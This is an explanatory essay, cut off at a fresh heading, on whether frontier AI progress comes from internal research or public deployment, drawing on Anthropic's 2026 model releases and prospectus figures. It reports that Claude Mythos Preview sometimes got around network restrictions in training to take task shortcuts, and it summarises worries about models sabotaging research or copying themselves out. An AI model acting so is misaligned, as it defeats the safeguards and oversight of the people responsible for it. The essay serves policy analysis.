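# Whether AI progress comes from research inside the laboratories or from public deployment, and what that means for regulation

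## How a frontier model is built, used inside the company and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a new model usually spends months inside the company before any customer can use it. People who want to change the speed or direction of AI progress disagree about where it comes from. Some credit the research departments, where staff and existing models write code and run experiments. Others credit the products, which bring in money and show the company how people use its models. The disagreement matters to lawmakers because a rule on selling a model may not affect the research behind it.

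### From an idea to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn one text into another. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and much of AI research is about finding better ways to do this.

Work on a new model starts with an idea, such as a change to the model's internal design or a stricter filter for the training text. A researcher writes the code for it, often with an AI model's help, and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the changed model does better, the team repeats the comparison at larger sizes, since an improvement in a small model can vanish in a big one. This takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train, test or run models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview,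 the company's report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, calls compute "a key ingredient" of research progress because promising ideas have to be shown to work at scale.

The ideas that survive go into one large training run. In this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. Such a run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages collected by its own crawler, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models.

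Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it usable. Paid workers pick the better of two answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage, the model is already using tools and taking actions on the company's computers. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and found that in about 0.01% of episodes the model had got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task.

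As a model trains, engineers save copies of its weights, called snapshots, and test them before training ends. Some tests are sets of questions, while others are more like practical exercises. In one, an outside group had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network, which the group estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The snapshot completed the attack, which no earlier frontier model had done. Staff can also start using a snapshot for their work before the final version exists, so training and internal use can overlap.

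Every step involves code, but AI can write most of that code without doing most of the research. Somebody still has to choose which ideas to test, find or make the data, interpret ambiguous results and get time on the chips. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them however long the script took to write. Anthropic names headcount, tooling and compute among the factors that determine the pace of progress. It expects that doubling the code each person writes, with everything else held constant, would fall far short of doubling that pace. The company makes this point while arguing that its model had not crossed one of its own risk thresholds, so it had a reason to favor that conclusion, though the need to wait for chips does not depend on its argument.

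### What "deployment" and "progress" can mean

"Deployment" can refer to four different events, which can be months apart. An engineer who says that her laboratory has deployed a model may mean that her colleagues have it, while a salesman means that customers can buy it. To the person running the data centre, deployment means that the model is answering requests. An economist who studies deployment is often counting the firms that use the model.

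The engineer means internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Some of the uses are routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models that followed Mythos Preview, describes a few typical sessions at the company. In one, an engineer had the model run a script that translated a set of safety-test prompts into six languages. In another, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models had it build a tool for steering a model's behaviour, run the experiment and report the graded results.

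That second session was both internal deployment and internal research. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that when a company uses its best system to speed up its own research, it affects which models the public gets later, and how soon. They add that staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give a model permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as permission to launch training runs. Stix and colleagues point out that companies have a strong motive to automate AI research, because the labour of AI researchers is the scarcest and most valuable they have. Outsiders find it hard to check how far any given company has gone, since internal use produces no sales, user reports or press reviews.

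Public release means making a model available to customers or the public, either as a service that runs on the company's machines or as weights that anyone can download. A company can instead give access only to a few selected organisations.

Serving, which engineers also call inference for customers, is the daily work of running the released model to answer requests. Customers pay by usage. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens of input, with a separate charge for output. Adoption, finally, is the uptake of released models by firms and people in their work. It can lag far behind release. A hospital's billing office, for example, may need a year to rebuild its procedures around a new model.

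"AI progress" is just as loose a phrase. It can mean frontier capability, which is what the best existing model can do, whether or not the public has access to it. It can also mean publicly available capability, which is what the best model on sale can do, less whatever the seller has blocked. Many people instead mean the economic effect, which is the change in output, prices, jobs or scientific results that comes from people using the models. A laboratory that trains a better model and keeps it to itself raises only frontier capability, while a company that halves the price of an old model may increase the economic effect without creating any new capability.

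### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, February to June 2026

Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 illustrate these distinctions. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, staff saw signs of unusually strong general abilities. The company had previously let employees use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it withheld the model from most staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including a replay of a week of real requests from the company's own programmers. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (aims of the model's own that conflict with its makers'). Anthropic made the first early version available for internal use on February 24.

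Anthropic later conceded that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only as staff used the model under monitoring. Internal deployment therefore also served as a test.

On April 7 the company announced Mythos Preview but declined to sell it. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). As far as the company's account shows, no law required this choice, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it either.

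Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the first group had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity, by the company's own count. Finding a flaw does not fix it, but this work affected the world outside the laboratory before any public release.

Between April and June, Anthropic released two other models to the public, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both were better than the models customers already had, but neither surpassed Mythos Preview on the index Anthropic uses to measure its frontier, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

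On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes this as a move from restricting a model to releasing a public version of it in less than three months. The timing is right, but Fable 5 was a new model rather than a public version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of this new model, with identical weights. On the company's index the new model scored 161.3, against 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview, and the error ranges overlap. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 came with extra classifiers, which are programs that detect particular subjects. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, ranks Fable 5 above every model the company had previously made generally available.

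Even then, the public did not get the model's full capability. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, Anthropic's apps send it to the older Opus 4.8. They do the same with attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers and, since a change within two days of the launch, with work on building frontier models. According to Fortune, Anthropic's early figures showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The gap between frontier capability and what customers could use had therefore nearly closed for most of them, but it had hardly changed for someone who wanted help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in that field.

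A US export-control order interrupted access to Fable 5 from June 12 until June 30, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Anthropic also continued to offer separate access for specialists. On October 6 it announced three tiers for vetted security professionals, who face fewer blocks than ordinary customers.

For six weeks, only Anthropic's staff, testers and participants in small pilots could use Mythos Preview, and another nine weeks passed before the public could buy a model of that class. Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that companies would keep a growing number of their best systems wholly internal, possibly for as long as those systems remained in service. This case only partly fits their prediction, because Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale but shared it with outsiders within weeks and sold a slightly stronger model soon after.

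Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, as enforceable only once a company releases a system externally. If it had been law during those fifteen weeks, regulators might have kept Mythos Preview from the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 from the market, but they could not have stopped Anthropic's researchers from using Mythos Preview in their daily work from February 24 onwards.

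Do frontier models become more capable mainly through what companies do before release, or does that progress depend on the money and feedback that release brings in? Which rules could therefore change how fast the models advance, rather than only when the public can use them?

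## The two positions and what each claims

People who credit AI progress to internal research argue that most regulation slows the economic effects of AI but hardly changes when a dangerous model first exists. They reason that the ideas, experiments and training runs that make a model more capable come before the company sells it, while most rules apply to the sale or to what customers do afterwards. Such rules can keep a model out of hospitals and law firms for years, delaying the profits, job losses and extra output it would have caused, but the company can go on training its next model in the meantime.

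People who credit deployment for AI progress make different claims. Some say that deployment produces most of AI's economic value, some that it determines how fast AI changes society, and others that research would run short of money and chips without it. Only the last claim contradicts the research position.

### The research position in a forum exchange

A plain version of the research position appeared in the comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote an essay for the other side, posted *Updating my AI timelines* there on December 5, 2022. He gave 2047 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defined by the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar significance. That date allowed for delays from regulation, which he expected to last 3 to 10 years rather than the 20 he had once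 imagined.

One commenter thought that regulation would delay broad use of AI but would not substantially change when AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. People might still be doing most of the economy's work at that point, even if AI could in theory do it for them. Someone replied that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most models, would have "a pretty straightforward effect on prolonging timelines". The commenter did not dispute this; the original remark was about rules against broad deployment and the replacement of jobs. Rules that slowed the development of dangerous systems would postpone the danger, the commenter wrote, but "by default this is much harder to make happen".

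So the position combines a claim about cause and effect with a guess about politics. The causal claim is that rules on use leave research alone, while limits on chips affect research and use together, because both need chips. Another comment in the thread added that more hardware allows more experiments with algorithms, so chip limits would slow the improvement of software as well. (How long a delay any particular tax would buy was in dispute, and one estimate was only months.)

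The political guess is that governments will mostly choose rules on use. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, another forum post, supports this guess by arguing that governments are by default more interested in dealing with a technology's effects than in preventing its development. One participant in the thread under Barnett's post was less sure, and gave a probability of more than 10% to controls that would leave the largest developers with less than a hundredth of the effective compute they would otherwise have had. Effective compute counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

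The post on governance advocacy also concedes that regulation aimed at short-term problems might delay AI development and make general AI less attractive to investors, though it says there will still be a "huge financial incentive" to train more general systems. But if rules on products can discourage investment in research, they do affect research, and the defensible version of the position is that this effect is small.

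Some people who share this worry expect the opposite effect. They argue that if a patchwork of local rules makes AI products hard to sell, companies will move chips and staff from serving customers to research. This is plausible in the short run, because a company that loses a market still has the chips it bought for that market and could use many of them to run experiments. The argument gets weaker over several years, since somebody has to pay for the next set of chips.

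### Dangerous capability before economic growth

The same issue came up in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected weaker AI to come before very powerful AI and to be useful enough to change the economy.

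Yudkowsky thought that regulation could keep useful AI from increasing economic growth. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky expected AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because the car would need government approval and the catastrophe would not. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. An AI that designed one in an hour would therefore get it to patients hardly any sooner. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the world ended abruptly.

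Most of that debate is about whether AI abilities will improve smoothly or in jumps, which has little to do with regulation. Yudkowsky's point about approval would hold even if Christiano were right about smooth progress, since a steadily improving product can still wait years for a licence. Christiano also argued that companies will optimise their systems for usefulness, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability. Customers' needs then influence what researchers work on, but a company could still aim for usefulness while a regulator kept its systems off the market.

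Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, makes the argument about timing more generally in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might result from different abilities and follow them after different delays. He compares using GDP to forecast AI with using the trend in global temperature to forecast how much coal and oil people will burn.

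One of his scenarios depends on price, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, which may take years of falling costs. But a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day to run one very clever adviser. As a historical parallel, he notes that European states controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth only picked up around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that growth could come first.

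This is a good argument against waiting for growth statistics before worrying, but a weaker one for the claim that deployment does not matter to research. Kokotajlo doubts that anything except AI could speed up the world economy soon, so he treats faster growth as an effect of AI. But to buy more chips, an AI company needs only paying customers, or investors who expect some, and it can have both while GDP grows at its usual rate.

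### Deployment as the source of economic value

Barnett later wrote *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) with Ege Erdil for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They respond to the view, which they attribute to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that AI will benefit the economy mainly by speeding up research and development.

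Erdil and Barnett start from growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour worked among its causes. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Roughly half of that came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more and better equipment. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part that extra equipment and labour cannot explain. This part includes new technology, but also better management and the spread of know-how between firms.

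The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour to research financed by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about 0.2 points for public research, based on a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023). The total is 0.4 points out of 1.9, or roughly a fifth of the growth.

They then compare what AI could add in research with what it could add elsewhere. By their figures, 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of 1% more research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI can do both kinds of work, the larger gain is in ordinary jobs. To test the objection that the statistics undercount research, they assume that research causes all growth in total factor productivity, though they think this assumption is unsupported. Even then,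 1% more research raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

These numbers support a claim about value, but they provide very little evidence about how AI models improve. They cover all research across the American economy, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Most of an airliner's value comes from carrying passengers, but engineers in a design office make the next one more efficient. Someone can accept every figure in the essay and still believe that frontier capability comes from internal research.

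Soon after the essay came out, critics argued that even if broad automation adds more to GDP, automated research on AI, chips and weapons might add more to a country's power, which competing governments may care about more. Others complained that the essay counted only economic value, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on output.

The two sides also disagreed about which jobs AI will take over first. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before research, because research takes more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. The example does not apply well to AI research, because nearly all of that work is done on a computer, though it still requires long-term planning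 and good judgement.

The critics gave several reasons to expect automated AI research early. AI researchers earn a great deal, so even an expensive automated substitute could be worth running. Their field also tolerates failure better than surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few laws require a human to do the job, and AI companies already have their own code and experiments to train on. If the critics are right, a laboratory could get much better at making models before most firms had automated anything.

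### Deployment as the limit on impact

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and diffusion, which is the adoption of those products and its spread through society. They argue that diffusion sets the pace at which AI affects society, and that it can only go as fast as people and institutions change. They expect it to take decades, and to be slowest where mistakes can kill. One precedent they cite is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around it, which took decades.

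*My AI Opinions*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason why AI might spread faster than earlier inventions. A firm that bought computers had to hire people to install and protect them. A sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and plan the training of the firm's employees. The essay gives regulation as the strongest reason to expect a longer gap.

The two camps' slogans exaggerate their disagreement on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor think a capable model can exist for years before the economy makes much use of it, and the LessWrong commenter agreed. But Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow diffusion gives society time to adapt, while the commenter feared that the catastrophe would come during those years.

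### Deployment as a condition of further progress

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI capability to advance mainly through larger amounts of compute, with research effort alone playing a smaller part. This claim does conflict with the research position.

Erdil and Barnett argue against the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI models that can do AI research find better algorithms, which let the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers find still better algorithms, and so on. In earlier work, Epoch AI estimated that this loop was about as likely as not to sustain itself if research needed only researchers' effort. Erdil and Barnett think research also needs experiments, and therefore chips, so a million automated researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

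How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In one standard formula, with R for research effort, C for compute and equal weight on each, research output is (½R^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so as R grows without limit and C stays at 1, the first term shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). With an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is about five times the starting output, however many researchers there are.

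Erdil and Barnett take 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that with a value like that, the loop would die out before it had made AI software ten times as efficient. To go further, the company would need more chips. AI could help produce them faster, but only if firms deployed it widely in the semiconductor industry and probably among its suppliers too.

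This is uncertain evidence about AI research, because the 0.7 figure describes factories, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research. They point out that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year. That fits their view, but they admit it cannot show how far researchers could make do without more compute. They also note that decades of better programming tools, and recently AI coding assistants, had not dramatically accelerated science. Critics replied that the coding assistants had only just become good, and that few organisations had had time to reorganise around them, which was a fair reply in early 2025. The critics also thought the essay should have considered a loop in which AI improves chip design as well as software, which would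 relax the limit on compute without waiting for the rest of the economy.

The more familiar form of the argument, which does not depend on a theory of automated researchers, is that sales pay for chips and staff, and companies learn what to improve from users' behaviour. If a ban on sales cut off enough of that money and information, it would slow internal research even if it did not cover that research.

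### The disagreement that remains

If a government banned the sale of new frontier models but let companies train and use them internally without restriction, people who hold the research position would expect almost no delay in the best internal model reaching a given level of ability. Those who think research depends on sales would expect a substantial delay. Economic growth figures and the speed of adoption in hospitals cannot settle this disagreement, because they don't measure what a laboratory does when it loses its customers.

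The effect of the ban depends heavily on its length. For six months, a company could train on chips it already owns with money it has already raised. Over ten years, it would have to replace most of its chips, and its investors would need a reason to keep paying, such as an expectation that the ban would end or that a government would become the customer. The effect also depends on how much automated researchers can do with a fixed stock of chips. If they can do a great deal, the laboratory needs less from the market, and the research position becomes stronger as models improve.

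This also means that a model can be invented before its public release and still depend on money from earlier deployments. Anthropic's researchers made Mythos Preview and used it internally before the company offered it to anyone outside. That sequence is evidence about where frontier capability first appears, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have afforded to train the model without revenue from its older models.

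### Danger is a separate question from pace

Much of the argument over pace comes from people worried about danger, but advanced AI can be dangerous even if progress is slow. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, explained why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public before its maker has decided whether to sell it. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

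A test just before release does nothing about harm that has already occurred inside the company. METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can withdraw a public service or stop its staff from using a model, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them.

Stix and colleagues made a similar argument in a report on internal deployment, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in April 2025. They worry that a company could use a misaligned system for its AI research, where the system might influence later systems until people lost control. They also fear that a company could use its best models to gather great power without outsiders noticing.

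Neither argument depends on how fast frontier AI advances. Someone could believe that progress would stall without customers and still want the weights of existing models to be protected. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about the danger from misaligned systems, because they expect organisations to make an AI prove itself in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. That is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but it does not cover theft, because a thief can use a model without any organisation having to trust it. It also does not fully describe the laboratories, because Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions during training, before Anthropic had given it any job.

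METR still supports testing before release, which can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. It also wants companies to monitor internal use and to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before most of their staff start using the model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview took place at about that point and missed the most concerning behaviours. METR also recommends that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do and avoid developing any that their safeguards could not handle. Following this advice would sometimes mean postponing a training run, which would make frontier development slower as well as safer.

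## What the companies spend on research and on serving customers

Company accounts show roughly how much the companies spend on making new models and on serving customers. Outsiders long had to piece these figures together from leaks, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private and published no accounts. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States.

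### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express's report on the prospectus. A year earlier, it had taken in $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute. Compute spending nearly quadrupled, but revenue grew 14-fold, so compute spending fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

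Anthropic reports its costs under three main headings. Cost of revenue is what it costs to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development covers training, experiments, researchers' pay and the staff's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud companies get for reselling Claude. Each heading includes some compute, so the research share has to be estimated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* does this by subtracting the cost of revenue, and an allowance for free users, from the total compute bill. The percentages below are shares of that bill.

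| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Serving customers, even counting free users, took no more than about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

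Compute spending shifted towards research because serving customers became cheaper. For each dollar of revenue in early 2025, Anthropic spent about 88 cents on serving paying customers and just over a dollar on training, research and internal use. A year later it spent about 15 cents on serving and 36 cents on the rest. Research spending therefore fell relative to revenue but grew as a share of compute spending.

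Chips are only part of the research budget. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculates that Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue) would fall from about 85% to 55.5% if half of research and development counted as a cost of revenue. That implies total research and development expenses of roughly $9.7 billion for the half-year. At least $5.9 billion of that was probably compute, and most of the rest would be pay.

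### The third quarter and the later amendments

Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2 to add its results for July to September. These results are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue rose to $17.0 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*), which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in the previous six months.

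Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from about 48% in the second, which interrupted the improvement in the first half. The second-quarter share is calculated from Tom's Hardware's figure of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute. About half of the third-quarter compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

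By its November 10 amendment, Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045. Anthropic can use the capacity it is buying for research or for serving customers, so the contracts show how much the company expects to grow but not how it will divide that capacity.

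### One pool of chips under several headings

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. The cost of running a chip belongs under cost of revenue when Claude answers a law firm's question, but under research and development when the same model on the same chip writes code for an Anthropic engineer's experiment, even though the chip does the same kind of work both times.

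"Training versus inference", a common way of describing the split, is a poor substitute for research versus serving customers. Inference means running a model, and researchers do a great deal of it, both in reinforcement learning and when they use finished models as assistants. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

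This use cost the company less than customers would have paid for it, since serving paying customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Still, internal use grew too fast to ignore. Some of it is AI research, such as running experiments and preparing training data, but sales and operations staff use Claude too. The $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use may therefore include some work that has little to do with improving models.

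Chip prices could also make each department's share of spending differ noticeably from its share of computing. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has already reserved. If short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, a department that used only short-term chips would get half as much computing for its money. The effect on the shares depends on which department bears the extra cost.

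Anthropic also had an incentive to book costs as research rather than as serving customers, because doing so raises gross margin, which investors watch closely. There is no sign in the published figures that it moved costs for this reason, but outsiders cannot check the division without knowing how the company made it.

OnlyCFO raises a more basic objection to the headings. Software companies also book development as research, but they can usually sell the result for years. At Anthropic, model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. When a product needs replacing that often, developing it looks more like a regular cost of staying in business. This is a good reason to doubt the 85% margin as a measure of profitability, but training is still separate from serving customers, because a company can train a model that no customer ever uses.

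### Experiments and final training runs

Companies use research compute for the final training run of each released model and for all the work before it, including training whole models that they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at around $5 billion. Only about $500 million of this went on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. (Their estimate does not cover what OpenAI spent on serving.)

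They wanted to know whether OpenAI was unusual, so they made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their research compute costs when they listed in Hong Kong. Neither company stated what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu estimated this from the number of arithmetic operations in each run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

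A chip's peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves. Suppose a run needs 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for most of the models. At 25% utilisation, the run takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. At 5% utilisation, the same run costs about $11 million.

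Final training runs made up 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training costs are very uncertain, and the article gives two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning. But final runs would make up most of the spending only if they cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, about four times the estimate at Z.ai and about five times at OpenAI.

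Shares of spending and computing can differ because some work uses chips less efficiently. Experiments tend to be less efficient because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug their code. OpenAI's experiments and other development work therefore probably accounted for less than 90% of its research computing, even though they took about 90% of the money.

Final training runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so looking at them alone understates what a frontier model costs. A rule that counted only the operations in a final run would leave out the rest of that work. A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work can skip many of the experiments and copy the result for much less money.

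If followers do save money this way, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Denain and Wu note Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

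### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2024 figures date from when the company was much smaller than it is now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments don't show how much of the compute was used to train models and how much to serve customers, so these totals can't be used to update the 2024 estimate.

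Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, or about 60% and 40% of the two combined. It calls these figures "somewhat speculative", but later filings make the $6.8 billion total look plausible. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. This implies costs of about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Epoch AI's total would then leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than Anthropic had spent in the quarter before.

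Epoch AI's breakdown also includes the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, using their published accounts. Research made up 79% of MiniMax's combined research and serving compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Z.ai had few sales at the time, so its high share mainly reflects how little it spent on serving.

For 2026, the companies' total computing is easier to estimate than how they divide it between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use, including rented chips, but the totals combine research and serving. Anthropic's accounts therefore remain the best evidence on the split at a frontier company, though they cover only one.

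### What follows from a spending share

Anthropic reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and that it assigns capacity wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. It could presumably have sold more access to Claude by giving customers more of its chips, but its accounts show that about two-thirds of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use. Its managers evidently expected that work to be worth more than the sales they gave up.

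They could be wrong about that, and a large share of spending would not prove that research causes most progress. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, but without them OpenAI would have had no new models to release. A cheap experiment can also contribute more to progress than many expensive ones that fail.

The shares also can't be used to predict what would happen if a government stopped one of the activities. If it banned Anthropic from serving customers, moving all the serving capacity to training, research and internal use would increase compute spending on those uses by at most about half, based on figures for the first half of 2026. But Anthropic would lose its revenue and still owe Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion under contracts that require payment whether or not it uses the chips. The shares don't show how long investors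 would cover those bills or whether the loss of revenue would slow research.

If the government stopped research instead, Anthropic would save a lot of money at first and would still earn money from its existing models. But its customers mostly pay for models less than six months old, so many would probably leave as soon as a competitor released something better.

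## How much of AI research is writing code

How far a laboratory could speed up its own research without releasing anything depends partly on how much of that research is writing code. A model that programs ten times as fast as researchers do could make research several times as fast if they mostly write code. If coding is a small part of their job, even a perfect programming model would leave most of the work as slow as before. Anthropic's accounts show that training, research and internal use take most of its compute, but they don't show how its researchers spend their time.

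### The tasks in AI research

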